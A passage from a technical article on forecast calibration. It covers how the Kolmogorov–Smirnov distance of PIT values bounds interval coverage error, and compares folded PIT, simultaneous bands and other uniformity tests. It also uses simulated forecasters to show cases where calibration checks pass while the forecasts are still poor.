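The distance is an abstract number, and most users care about coverage. The two are linked by a short argument. Take a central interval with nominal coverage λ, and let a = (1−λ)/2 and b = (1+λ)/2 be the PIT values at its ends. The empirical coverage is the share of PIT values between a and b, which is Ĝ(b) − Ĝ(a), and the nominal coverage is b − a. Subtracting one from the other gives

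coverage − λ = [Ĝ(b) − b] − [Ĝ(a) − a].

Each bracket is a gap between the staircase and the diagonal, so its absolute value is at most D. The observed coverage of any central interval therefore differs from its nominal coverage by at most 2D. (If a PIT value equals a exactly, the interval includes it, and the second bracket uses the height just before the step, where the gap is also at most D.) The same argument works for an interval between any two forecast quantiles. For a one-sided interval, only one bracket remains, so the bound is D.

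For the hand-worked sample the bound is 28 points, and the 80% intervals were 20 points short.

An interval's coverage error reaches the bound when the gaps at its two endpoints both equal the KS distance in size and have opposite signs. For the forecaster whose standard deviation is too small, the gap is +0.044 at u = 0.137 and −0.044 at u = 0.863, so the interval between those points, with nominal coverage 72.5%, covers 63.7% of outcomes, a shortfall of 8.8 points. Bias gives gaps of the same sign, which largely cancel in a central interval. If a forecaster's standard deviation is correct but the mean is 0.3 standard deviations too high, the KS distance is 0.119 and the bound is 24 points, but the 90% intervals cover 88.5% of outcomes.

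Pion and Vazquez prove that the 2D limit also holds for the integrated absolute error, a measure Marrel and Iooss introduced that averages the absolute coverage error over all nominal levels from 0 to 100%. This follows because each error is at most 2D. The average is usually well below the limit. It is 5.8 points for the narrow forecaster, where the limit is 8.8, and 9.2 points for the ten values above, where the limit is 28.

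Their experiments also show why the KS distance cannot replace the coverage table. They fitted Gaussian processes to standard test functions, checked them on 4,000 points, and repeated this 100 times. On a six-dimensional function, the ordinary Gaussian process and a recalibrated one both had an average distance of 0.06, but the ordinary one's 90% intervals covered 85% of outcomes and the recalibrated one's covered 89%. On the Branin function, the ordinary process had a distance of 0.24, while its 90% and 95% intervals covered practically all outcomes. A table with only those two rows would have understated how poorly calibrated the forecasts were, because coverage cannot exceed 100% and the errors could therefore be at most 10 and 5 points.

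The same inequality implies that the KS distance is at least half of the largest error in the coverage table. If a paper reports a distance of 0.02 and 84% coverage from nominal 90% intervals, the two figures cannot come from the same outcomes, because a six-point error requires a distance of at least 0.03. In the Stateline wind data, the autoregressive method's 50% intervals covered 55.6% of outcomes, so its KS distance is at least 0.028. The cutoff for 5,136 independent outcomes is 0.019, so the KS test would reject the method even though its 90% coverage is nearly perfect.

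### The folded PIT and a band around the coverage curve

The factor of two arises because a central interval has two ends. Folding the PIT values to v = |2u − 1| removes it. The empirical CDF of v is the coverage curve, which gives the empirical coverage at every level instead of only a few.

If u is uniform, so is v, because v ≤ λ exactly when u lies between (1−λ)/2 and (1+λ)/2, which has probability λ. The KS distance of the folded values therefore has the same null distribution and cutoff as the ordinary one. It equals the largest coverage error at any level. For the ten values above, the folded values in order are 0.04, 0.12, 0.32, 0.38, 0.66, 0.66, 0.84, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.96. Their KS distance is 0.26, because just below the 66% level only four of the ten outcomes are inside the intervals. The average KS distance for ten calibrated outcomes is about 0.27.

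Valentin turns the cutoff into a joint band by drawing lines 1.36/√n above and below the diagonal, and accepts the forecasts if the coverage curve stays between them at every level. The band extends 13.6 percentage points either side of the diagonal with 100 outcomes, and 7.1 with 365, a year of daily forecasts. A calibrated forecaster's curve has a 5% chance of leaving the band anywhere, so the analyst can inspect any number of levels without further correction for multiple tests. The band can also be drawn around the observed curve, in which case it contains the true coverage curve at all levels together in at least 95% of samples.

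This works because the null distribution accounts for the correlation between coverages at different levels, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. In large samples, a calibrated forecaster's coverage errors from level 0% to 100% behave like a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. The KS cutoff is based on how far such a path strays from zero. Valentin reports that with 100 outcomes whose standard deviation is 10% larger than forecast, the KS test rejects clearly more often than nine coverage tests with a Bonferroni correction.

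However, the advantage depends on the level. The band has the same width everywhere, but the chance variation of a coverage share is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0 and 100%. Compared with Bonferroni limits for ten levels, the KS band is narrower only between nominal levels of about 37% and 63%. At the 90% level with 100 outcomes, the KS band leads to rejection only when 76 or fewer outcomes fall inside their intervals. This detects the narrow forecaster about 5% of the time, against 25% for the Bonferroni test and 55% for a single test of the 90% row. An analyst who cares about 90% intervals should test them directly and use the band for the rest of the curve.

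The ordinary KS distance is less sensitive to departures from uniformity near 0 and 1. For this reason, *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) supplements the KS test with an Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to departures near the two ends.

Folding helps when the error is in the width of the forecasts. For the narrow forecaster, it doubles the distance from 0.044 to 0.088 and leaves the cutoff unchanged, so the test needs about 240 outcomes instead of about 950 for a better than even chance of rejecting calibration. But folding discards which side of the median each outcome fell on.

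For safety-critical uses, Valentin keeps only the lower half of the band. The one-sided cutoff is √(ln 20 / (2n)), or about 1.22/√n, which is 12.2 percentage points at n = 100. *Embedding Model-form Uncertainty in Probabilistic Calibration of Digital Twins for Bridges* (2026) also compares a structural model's predictions with sensor readings using both a two-sided KS statistic and a one-sided version that penalizes only predictive distributions that are too narrow.

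### The pooled distance is a different quantity

Some papers report a KS distance computed without PIT values. The analyst averages the forecast CDFs over all cases, or pools random draws from all the forecasts, and measures the largest gap between the resulting CDF and the empirical CDF of the outcomes. This pooled distance tests what Gneiting and colleagues call marginal calibration, which means that the average forecast distribution matches the distribution of the outcomes.

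If the forecaster issues the same distribution F every time, the KS distance of the PIT values equals the KS distance between the outcomes' CDF and the average forecast CDF. The average forecast CDF is then F, and comparing the outcomes' CDF with F at x is the same as comparing the PIT values' CDF with the diagonal at u = F(x). For the narrow forecaster, both distances are 0.044.

When forecasts vary from case to case, the PIT distance and the pooled distance can disagree. Gneiting and colleagues give the example of a "sign-biased" forecaster. Each day, μ is drawn from N(0, 1) and the outcome from N(μ, 1). The forecaster knows μ but issues N(−μ, 1), predicting cold when the day is likely to be warm and vice versa. Over many days, the average forecast distribution and the distribution of outcomes both approach N(0, 2), so the pooled distance approaches 0.

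The outcome is μ plus a standard normal error e, and the forecast is centred at −μ, so the PIT value is Φ(2μ + e). Calibration requires 2μ + e to have variance 1, but its variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The share of PIT values at or below u is therefore Φ(x/√5), where x is the standard normal quantile of u. The largest gap between this share and u is 0.185, at x = ±1.42. With about 55 outcomes, the KS test has a better than even chance of rejecting calibration. Coverage is also far too low, as the 50% intervals contain 24% of outcomes and the 90% intervals contain 54%.

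The PIT values can also be uniform when the pooled distance is not zero, so neither distance can replace the other. Another of their forecasters predicts an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Its PIT values are exactly uniform, but its average forecast is too spread out, and the pooled distance is 0.028.

The usual cutoff is also wrong for the pooled distance when forecasts vary. For a forecaster who issues the true N(μ, 1) every day, the standard error of the pooled gap at zero is 0.41/√n, while the KS null distribution is based on 0.50/√n at its midpoint. The standard error is smaller because the forecasts already account for the variation in outcomes that comes from μ. A test with the 1.36/√n cutoff therefore rejects calibrated forecasts less than 5% of the time and has less power than a test with the correct cutoff.

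*Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies using a Highly Granular Crystal ECAL* (2026), a study of a particle detector, defines both the plain KS statistic and a "PIT-KS" statistic, and uses the second only when the predicted CDF changes from one observation to the next. Few papers are this explicit, but when the text is unclear, the software call usually shows which distance was computed. A one-sample KS function applied to the PIT values with the uniform distribution as reference gives the PIT distance, and a two-sample function applied to outcomes and pooled forecast draws gives the pooled distance.

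## Errors that one check sees and the other misses

If the KS distance is D, the coverage error of any central interval is at most 2D. But D can be large even when central intervals have correct coverage at every level, because errors on the two sides of the forecast median can cancel. The bound is also weak at high nominal levels. A distance of 0.025, for example, allows 95% intervals to cover only 90% of outcomes.

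### Correct coverage with a KS distance of 0.25

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts the distribution F of one day's peak electricity demand, but the record mistakenly holds the higher of the peaks on two independent days, both with distribution F. The recorded value is at or below the forecast u-quantile exactly when both peaks are, which has probability u². The PIT values therefore have CDF u² and density 2u.

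A central interval with nominal coverage 1 − α corresponds to PIT values between α/2 and 1 − α/2. Its true coverage is

(1 − α/2)² − (α/2)² = (1 − α/2 − α/2)(1 − α/2 + α/2) = 1 − α,

which is exactly the nominal figure, whatever α is. If F is N(0, 1), the outcomes have mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.83. The forecasts are too low, which reduces coverage, and too wide, which raises it, and the two effects cancel at every level.

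When the probability integral transform has the distribution function u² instead of u, the gap between the two is largest at u = 0.5, where it is 0.25, so only a quarter of the outcomes fall below the forecast median. The KS cutoff drops to 0.25 at about 30 outcomes, and with 100 outcomes the test rejects these forecasts more than 99% of the time. A coverage table detects the error only if it counts misses on each side of the interval separately. At the 90% level, 0.25% of outcomes fall below the interval and 9.75% above it, compared with 5% on each side for a calibrated forecaster.

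Folding the PIT values, which replaces u with |2u − 1|, removes the evidence of this error. A folded value v comes from u = (1 − v)/2 or u = (1 + v)/2, where the PIT density is 1 − v and 1 + v respectively. These densities average to 1 for every v, so the folded values are exactly uniform, and a KS test on them at the 5% level rejects at most 5% of the time, however many outcomes there are. The folded values are also uniform whenever the excess of outcomes at u equals the shortfall at 1 − u. In the extreme case, no outcome falls below the forecast median and the KS distance is 0.5, but coverage is still right at every level.

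Valentin writes that the KS test on the folded PIT "detects departures in any direction", but the larger-of-two forecaster is a counterexample. Elsewhere in the paper, Valentin describes the one-sided folded test as effectively blind to bias and recommends the two-sided KS test to users who must detect bias. This advice is correct only if they apply the test to the raw PIT values.

In the paper's weather example, a regression on the previous 30 days forecast the daily high temperature at one station throughout 2016, with a small bias. The KS test on the 365 raw PIT values rejected calibration with a p-value of 0.001. The one-sided folded test did not reject it, and Valentin reports a similar result from the two-sided folded test.

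An ordinary bias does affect the folded values, but only slightly. For the forecaster in the previous section whose mean is 0.3 standard deviations too high, folding reduces the KS distance from 0.119 to 0.021. The cutoff falls to 0.119 at about 130 outcomes and to 0.021 at about 4,000. For a shifted normal forecast, the folded values move slightly towards 1 and coverage falls. Valentin also states the opposite, that bias pushes folded values towards 0, which would raise coverage.

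### A small KS distance with 95% intervals that cover 90%

A calibrated forecaster's 95% interval leaves 2.5% of outcomes in each tail. Suppose instead that 5% of outcomes land in each tail, and that the PIT values are spread evenly within each region, with density 2 in the tails and 0.947 between them. The 95% intervals then cover 90% of outcomes.

By u = 0.025 the share of PIT values has reached 0.05, a gap of 0.025. The gap shrinks steadily to zero at the median and reaches −0.025 at u = 0.975. The KS distance is therefore 0.025, which is below the cutoff of 0.043 for 1,000 outcomes. Chance variation adds to the gap in a sample, but the KS test still rejects this forecaster only about one time in five.

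With 1,000 outcomes, the standard error at the coverage table's 95% level is 0.69 points, so the five-point shortfall is more than seven standard errors. Even with only 250 outcomes, a binomial test of that row alone would reject the forecaster more than 80% of the time. The table must include a high level to detect this error. With 1,000 outcomes, coverage at the 50% level is 47.4%, only 1.7 standard errors low, but coverage at the 90% level is 85.3%, five standard errors low.

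Folding doubles the distance to 0.05, as it did for the narrow forecaster, and the folded test rejects about nine times in ten with 1,000 outcomes. With 250 outcomes it rejects only about one time in four, far less often than the test of the 95% row. Valentin's weather forecasts may have a milder form of the same error. The one-sided folded KS test accepted them, but binomial tests at 18 levels with a Bonferroni correction rejected them because coverage was too low at several of the highest levels.

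### Why the KS distance is weak in the tails

Like a coverage share, the share of PIT values at or below u varies most by chance in the middle. For calibrated forecasts and 1,000 outcomes, its standard deviation √(u(1−u)/n) is 0.0158 at u = 0.5 and 0.0049 at u = 0.025. The KS test uses the same cutoff, 0.043, for the gap between this share and u at every u. That cutoff is 2.7 standard deviations at the median but 8.7 at u = 0.025. Calibrated forecasts should have about 25 of 1,000 outcomes below the 2.5% quantile, but the count can reach 67 without exceeding the KS cutoff.

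*Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* (2016) measures this imbalance with the local level, the probability that a calibrated sample crosses the test's limit at a particular u. Under a normal approximation, the local level of a one-sided 5% KS test in large samples peaks at 0.7% at the median and falls to 0.002% at u = 0.1 and practically zero at u = 0.025. Almost all of the test's false rejections therefore come from the middle of the distribution, which is where it has power.

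### Tests that combine the gaps differently

Several other statistics use the same gaps between the empirical CDF Ĝ(u) and the diagonal. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up squared gaps over the whole range with equal weight, so a moderate error over a wide range counts for more than it does in the KS distance. From the sorted PIT values it is

W² = 1/(12n) + Σ (u(i) − (2i−1)/(2n))².

The Anderson–Darling statistic divides each squared gap by u(1−u) before adding. This gives a gap at u = 0.025 ten times the weight of an equal gap at the median. MathWorld's *Anderson-Darling Statistic* gives the formula for computing it:

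A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i−1) [ln u(i) + ln(1 − u(n+1−i))].

Programmers can test their code on the ten PIT values in the worked calculation of the KS distance, for which W² is 0.038 and A² is 0.37. A PIT value of exactly 0 or 1 makes A² infinite. For a normal forecast, double-precision arithmetic rounds the PIT value u to 1 when the outcome is more than about 8.3 standard deviations above the mean, so code should compute 1 − u directly from the upper tail.

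NIST's *Anderson-Darling Test*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, notes that the test's critical values depend on the distribution tested. This dependence matters when an analyst estimates the distribution's parameters from the same sample. Forecasts issued before the outcomes don't have this problem, so the same critical values apply to all of them, as with the KS distance.

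Kuiper's statistic is the largest gap above the diagonal plus the largest gap below it. Watson's statistic, W² − n(ū − 0.5)², where ū is the mean PIT value, removes most of the effect of a bias. Both were designed for points on a circle, which has no natural starting point. Pearson's chi-squared test uses counts in bins instead of the CDF.

The table applies all of these to the doubled-tails forecaster with 1,000 outcomes.

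| Statistic | What it measures | 5% cutoff | Average with doubled tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS distance | largest gap | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Cramér–von Mises | squared gaps, equal weight | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Kuiper | largest gap above plus largest gap below | 0.055 | 0.064 |
| Watson | squared gaps, less the shift in the mean | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Anderson–Darling | squared gaps divided by u(1−u) | 2.5 | 4.2 |
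| Chi-squared, 20 equal bins | differences in bin counts | 30 | 44 |

On average, the KS and Cramér–von Mises statistics are below their cutoffs, and the other four are above theirs. Kuiper's and Watson's statistics do well here because the gaps have opposite signs at the two ends. They would do worse if all the extra outcomes fell in one tail.

The chi-squared test ignores the order of the bins, so it gives a steady slope across the histogram the same weight as the same differences scattered at random. It is good at detecting local errors. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* (2003) recasts likelihood-ratio tests of interval forecasts as chi-squared tests and extends them to whole distributions. The analyst has to choose the number of bins, which involves a trade-off that Kipnis (2026) explains in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*. Wide bins average out errors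 inside them, while narrow bins hold too few outcomes.

Kipnis's example is a PIT density that oscillates 50 times between 0.8 and 1.2. Fifty equal bins would each contain one full cycle and show nothing. The KS distance is only 0.0006, so the KS cutoff would not fall that low until about 4.5 million outcomes. Kipnis derives the largest number of bins that still keeps the combined probability of a false alarm and a missed error below a chosen limit R:

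n²ε⁴ / (8z²), with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2),

where ε is the area between the PIT density and the flat line. With 5,000 outcomes, ε = 0.127 and R = 0.1, this gives 303 bins, enough to resolve the oscillation. With 1,000 outcomes it gives 12, which is far too few, so a sample of that size cannot reliably reveal the error.

### Bands that follow the chance variation

The KS statistic can be adjusted for the uneven variation by dividing each gap by its standard deviation. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) describes this adjustment and its drawback, oversensitivity in the tails. A single outcome can decide the result. If one of n outcomes has a PIT value of 0.01/n, the empirical CDF there is 1/n instead of the expected 0.01/n, a gap of almost ten standard deviations. Yet one calibrated sample in a hundred has a PIT value that low. According to *Weighted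 Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2012), which derives the distribution of such a statistic between u = 1/(n+1) and u = n/(n+1), the 5% cutoff grows with n, so no constant like 1.36 works for every n.

The normal approximation behind the standard deviation fails at the extremes, but exact probabilities avoid the problem. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, study a test that computes, for each sorted PIT value, the exact probability of a value at least that extreme if the forecasts are calibrated. The test statistic is the smallest of these probabilities. They prove that the test is asymptotically optimal for detecting many kinds of departure in which a small fraction of outcomes comes from a slightly different distribution. They argue that even the Anderson–Darling statistic mishandles the extreme tails.

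*Graphical test for discrete uniformity and its applications in goodness-of-fit evaluation* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2022) uses the same idea to draw simultaneous bands around the diagonal. The empirical CDF of a calibrated sample lies entirely inside these bands with 95% probability. The paper builds on a 2013 method by Aldor-Noiman and colleagues, and the bands can be computed by simulation.

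1. Choose points z between 0 and 1 at which to evaluate the empirical CDF. At each, the number of PIT values at or below z in a calibrated sample is binomial with n trials and probability z.
2. Simulate many samples of n uniform numbers. For each, compute the two-sided binomial tail probability at every point and keep the smallest.
3. Take the 5% quantile of these smallest values and call it γ.
4. At each point, set the lower and upper limits at the γ/2 and 1 − γ/2 quantiles of the binomial distribution.

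Säilynoja and colleagues also give a faster method. It works from point to point to compute the exact probability of staying inside the bands, and searches for the γ that brings this probability closest to 95%. For 250 outcomes, it cut the computing time on a 2015 laptop from 10 seconds to 0.6 seconds.

The limits are about three standard deviations from the diagonal everywhere. For 1,000 outcomes, they are slightly wider than the KS band at the median and much narrower at the ends. They allow only about 42 outcomes below the 2.5% quantile, while the KS test allows 67. The doubled-tails forecaster has an average of 50 outcomes there and another 50 above the 97.5% quantile, so nearly every sample of 1,000 would cross the limits.

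Säilynoja and colleagues recommend plotting the difference Ĝ(u) − u, because in large samples the bands are too narrow to see on an ordinary CDF plot. The difference plot also makes the signs of the gaps easy to see. Bias produces a single dip or arch, and forecasts that are too narrow produce an arch followed by a dip. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, colour the parts of the curve that contribute most to a rejection.

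### How the tests compare in simulations

Noceti, Smith and Hodges (2003), in *An evaluation of tests of distributional forecasts*, compared five statistics on PIT values from forecasts whose errors had the wrong mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis. They found that the KS statistic had the lowest power of the five and that the Anderson–Darling statistic always outperformed it.

Blinov and Lemeshko (2015), in *The Comparative Analysis of Tests in the Problem of Testing the Hypothesis*, ranked 32 uniformity tests by their power to detect three beta distributions close to uniform. They simulated the distribution of each test statistic with 1.66 million samples. If the samples are treated as PIT values, Beta(1.5, 1.5) has a hump in the middle and a variance of 0.0625, about what forecasts 30% too wide would produce. Beta(0.8, 1) has the same mean as the PIT values of normal forecasts that are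 a fifth of a standard deviation too high, and Beta(1.1, 0.9) corresponds to forecasts that are slightly too low. The table gives the percentage of samples of 100 that each test rejected at the 10% level.

| Test | Too wide | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 32.2 | 54.2 | 45.0 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 35.8 | 59.5 | 50.7 |
| Anderson–Darling | 50.5 | 64.8 | 52.6 |
| Kuiper | 73.6 | 36.4 | 25.4 |
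| Watson | 77.9 | 35.6 | 25.7 |
| Pearson chi-squared | 59.3 | 44.8 | 37.4 |
| Neyman–Barton N₂ | 83.7 | 59.7 | 44.7 |

The Anderson–Darling test was the most powerful of all 32 tests against both biased alternatives, and more powerful than the KS test against all three alternatives. Watson's and Kuiper's tests were more than twice as powerful as the KS test against excess width, but clearly weaker against bias. The N₂ test did well against all three. It adds the squares of two standardised quantities, which measure how far the mean PIT value is from 1/2 and how widely the PIT values spread around 1/2. An entropy-based test was the most powerful against excess width, rejecting 88.3% of those samples, but it rejected only 27% of the biased samples.

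Blinov and Lemeshko found that, in small samples, most of the tests rejected the hump-shaped alternative less often than truly uniform samples. Kuiper's, Watson's and the chi-squared test were among the exceptions. When PIT values crowd towards the middle, their empirical CDF varies less at the ends, so a small sample looks unusually close to the diagonal. Passing a KS test on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are not too wide.

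None of the three alternatives has the U shape that forecasts with too little spread produce, although too little spread is the more dangerous error for most users. Säilynoja and colleagues did test this shape. They distorted uniform samples of 100 values in three ways, varying the strength and direction of each distortion, and drew 100,000 samples for each setting. One distortion pushed values towards one end, and the other two pushed them towards both ends or towards the middle. They compared their bands with the KS test and with the tests that *A comparison of uniformity tests* (2005), which covered more than thirty tests, had recommended for each distortion. The bands performed about as well as the recommended tests, except when one of the distortions, for which Watson's test was recommended, crowded values around the middle.

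### Choosing a check for a suspected error

These results point to different checks for different errors.

| Suspected error | Suitable checks | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Anderson–Darling or KS test on raw PIT values; misses counted on each side | coverage without separate sides; folded PIT; Watson's test |
| Wrong width | coverage table; KS test on folded PIT values; Watson's or Kuiper's test | KS test on raw PIT values |
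| Wrong tails | binomial test of the 95% or 99% row, with misses on each side; Anderson–Darling test; simultaneous bands | KS test; 50% coverage |
| Wrong shape | plot of Ĝ(u) − u with simultaneous bands; chi-squared test with enough bins | coverage at one or two levels |

Blinov and Lemeshko advise using several tests that measure different things. An analyst should choose the tests before seeing the outcomes and divide the error rate between them, for example by running a raw Anderson–Darling test for bias and a folded KS test for width at 2.5% each. An analyst with no particular error in mind can use the simultaneous bands alone, since they respond to bias, width and tail errors, and the plot shows where the forecasts go wrong.

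## Forecasts that pass both checks and are still wrong

All the tests in the previous section use pooled PIT values. If forecasts run too high in some cases and too low in others, the errors can cancel and leave the pooled values uniform. Coverage is then right at every level, the KS distance shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and no uniformity test of the pooled values can detect the errors.

### Four forecasters and 10,000 cases

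Gneiting and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation. In each of 10,000 cases, a program draws μ from N(0, 1) and then an outcome from N(μ, 1). In a weather setting, μ would stand for everything a forecaster could know about the current state of the atmosphere. Four forecasters predict the same outcomes.

- The ideal forecaster issues the true distribution, N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues N(0, 2), the distribution of outcomes over all cases.
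- The unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is +1 or −1 at random.
- Hamill's forecaster hands each case at random to one of three students. One issues N(μ + ½, 1), another N(μ − ½, 1) and another N(μ, 1.3²). The meteorologist Thomas Hamill published an example of this kind in 2001.

The log score in the table is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. Like the CRPS, it is a proper score, and lower is better.

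| Forecaster | Inside 50% intervals | Inside 90% intervals | Mean width, 50% | Mean width, 90% | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

All four PIT histograms are essentially flat, and the coverage columns do not identify the ideal forecaster. With 10,000 cases, the binomial standard error at the 50% level is 0.50 percentage points, so the ideal forecaster's 51.2% is 2.4 standard errors above nominal. A binomial test of that row alone would reject the forecasts with a p-value of 0.016, but they are correct by construction and the deviation is due to chance. A reader who chose by coverage would pick the unfocused forecaster, whose two figures are each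 within 0.1 points of nominal.

The four forecasters do differ in interval width and score. The ideal forecaster has the narrowest intervals and the best scores, and the climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% wider.

### How the errors cancel

The climatological forecaster's PIT values are uniform because the outcomes, taken together, follow N(0, 2). But only 16% of outcomes fall below the forecast median when μ = 1, and 84% do when μ = −1.

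The cancellation is also exact for the unfocused forecaster, but for a different reason. With all values measured from μ, let x be the p-quantile of the forecast when τ = +1. The forecast for τ = −1 has the same shape but is shifted one unit lower, so its p-quantile is x − 1. The outcome falls below these quantiles with probabilities Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1). Their average, ½{Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)}, is the forecast CDF for τ = +1 at x, which equals p by the definition of x. Yet the outcome falls below the forecast median 69% of the time when τ = +1 and 31% of the time when τ = −1.

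Hamill's forecaster comes close to uniformity without reaching it. Let z be the standard normal quantile of p. The student who forecasts half a unit too high has a PIT value at or below p when the outcome is at or below μ + ½ + z, which has probability Φ(z + ½). The same reasoning for the other two students gives the share of all PIT values at or below p:

⅓ [Φ(z + ½) + Φ(z − ½) + Φ(1.3z)].

This differs from p by at most 0.0032, with the largest differences near p = 0.03 and p = 0.97. The two biased students together produce a U-shaped histogram, the student with wide forecasts produces a hump-shaped one, and the combined histogram is almost flat. In the long run, the 90% intervals cover 85.8% of outcomes for each biased student and 96.8% for the student with wide forecasts, an average of 89.4% over the three students.

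Every forecast is wrong, and two in three are off-centre by half a standard deviation, but the KS distance is 0.0032. With 10,000 cases the KS cutoff is 0.0136, more than four times as large, and it falls to 0.0032 only at about 180,000 cases. Coverage errors can be at most twice the KS distance, or 0.64 percentage points. They reach that limit near the 95% level, where true coverage is 94.4%. With 10,000 cases, a binomial test of a 95% row would detect this shortfall about four times in five. But few readers would worry about a shortfall of 0.6 points, and its size doesn't show how bad the individual forecasts are.

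### Narrow intervals with the right coverage

Gneiting and colleagues propose choosing the sharpest forecaster among those that are calibrated. They conjecture that this is equivalent to looking for the ideal forecaster if calibration is defined strongly enough. They prove by construction that requiring uniform PIT values is too weak a definition.

In a numerical example, outcomes come from N(0, 1) on odd days and from N(0, 0.1²) on even days. The forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.2²) on odd days, and the same distribution shrunk to half its width on even days. The pooled PIT values are exactly uniform. The central 50% intervals cover 20% of outcomes on odd days and 80% on even days, so 50% overall. Their average width is 0.38, against 0.74 for a forecaster who issues the true distributions. Someone comparing coverage and width at that level would therefore prefer the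 wrong forecaster.

### The objection from time-series forecasting

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, replied that the four-forecaster simulation is a weak basis for distrusting the usual checks, because some of its features are unrealistic for time series. Each μ is drawn independently, so past outcomes contain no information that a forecaster could neglect. In most economic series, past outcomes are informative, and a forecaster who ignores some of that information makes errors that are related from one period to the next. A test of independence on the PIT values can detect this.

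Mitchell and Wallis's alternative is a series in which each value depends on the two before it, y(t) = φ₁y(t−1) + φ₂y(t−2) + noise, with normal noise. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, describes the competing forecasters. The ideal forecaster uses both earlier values, a second uses only the latest one, and a third receives data a period late and uses only y(t−2). The second and third issue the correct distribution given the one value they use, so their PIT values are uniform. But when φ₁ = 0.5 and φ₂ = 0.3, the correlation between successive forecast errors is −0.21 for the second forecaster and 0.35 for the third, and a few hundred forecasts are enough to detect either correlation. Mitchell and Wallis conclude that there is no need for a separate criterion of sharpness.

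Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts: a comment*, criticized both papers, arguing that the information a forecast is conditioned on is what matters and that time order is only one case of this. If forecasters use only the series' own history and predict one step ahead, uniform and independent PIT values are equivalent to ideal forecasts. The equivalence fails if they can also use other information, such as a second series. For example, the climatological forecaster's PIT values are uniform and independent, although the forecasts ignore μ. For forecasts several steps ahead, the equivalence fails in the other direction, because even ideal forecasts generally have dependent PIT values.

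Independence tests can miss a great deal even within a single series. Tsyplakov constructs a series in which each value is a scrambled function of the previous value plus a little normal noise with variance λ. The scrambling is irregular enough that the series looks like independent draws from N(0, 1), so a forecaster who always issues N(0, 1) passes the usual tests. Someone who knew the scrambling rule could issue forecasts with variance λ, which can be arbitrarily small. With λ = 0.01, their intervals would be ten times narrower. The example is somewhat artificial, as Tsyplakov says, but it shows that passing these tests does not rule out the possibility of much more precise forecasts.

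The objection therefore holds for one-step forecasts built from a series' own past values. It is less reassuring for a regression model checked on independent test points, where the order of the cases carries no information and the information the model neglects is in the inputs.

### Where uniform PIT values stand among the notions of calibration

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) arranges the notions of calibration by which implies which. Auto-calibration, a term Tsyplakov introduced, is the strongest notion that involves only forecasts and outcomes, and it implies all the others of that kind in the table below. It requires that, among all cases in which the forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The notion in the last row is stronger still because it also involves all the information the forecaster could have used.

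| Notion | Requirement | Climatological | Unfocused | Hamill's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal calibration | the average forecast matches the distribution of all outcomes | yes | no | no |
| Probabilistic calibration | the PIT values are uniform over all cases | yes | yes | off by 0.0032 |
| Conditional exceedance calibration | for every p, a share p of outcomes falls below the forecast p-quantile among cases where that quantile has the same value | yes | no | no |
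| Auto-calibration | outcomes follow the forecast among cases with the same forecast | yes | no | no |
| Calibration given the inputs | each forecast is the distribution of the outcome given μ | no | no | no |

Conditional exceedance calibration implies probabilistic calibration (uniform PIT values). Resin and colleagues put probabilistic calibration in the bottom row of their hierarchy, among the notions that are easy to check but weak. Uniform PIT values are still enough for a user who needs only nominal coverage on average over all cases.

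The stronger notions of calibration are harder to check. A forecaster of a continuous quantity rarely issues the same distribution twice, so there are seldom enough matching cases to test auto-calibration, which Resin and colleagues call very difficult, if not impossible, to check. Checking the notions in the middle of the hierarchy takes a separate diagram for each quantile or threshold, and forecasts can pass there and still fail auto-calibration. In one of their examples, with six forecasts for an outcome that has three possible values, two of the forecasts give the lowest value a probability of 40%. That value occurs 60% of the time after one and 20% after the other. These frequencies average to the forecast 40%, and the errors cancel in the same way at every quantile and threshold.

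The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated, so its forecasts are arguably not wrong, because they correctly reflect the uncertainty that remains given the information it used. But they are nearly useless to someone deciding whether to cancel a flight tomorrow, and neither the coverage table nor the KS distance shows this.

Pion and Vazquez give a case that nobody would defend as honest. The unknown function is constant, f(x) = c, and the inputs x are uniform between 0 and 1. The forecast at x is normal with standard deviation 1 and mean c + Φ⁻¹(x), which runs over the whole real line as x goes from 0 to 1. The PIT value at x is

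Φ(c − c − Φ⁻¹(x)) = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(x)) = 1 − x,

which is exactly uniform. Coverage is exact at every level too, but only over the whole range of inputs. The 90% interval contains c for every x between 0.05 and 0.95 and for no other x. Pion and Vazquez conclude that calibration is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend scoring rules alongside it.

### Recalibrating until the PIT values are uniform

It is easy to get a small KS distance by recalibrating the forecasts. The usual method, which Kuleshov and colleagues popularised in 2018, estimates the CDF of the PIT values, Ĝ, on held-out data and replaces each forecast F(y) with Ĝ(F(y)). Each PIT value u then becomes Ĝ(u), and these new values are uniform up to estimation error, however good or bad the original forecasts were.

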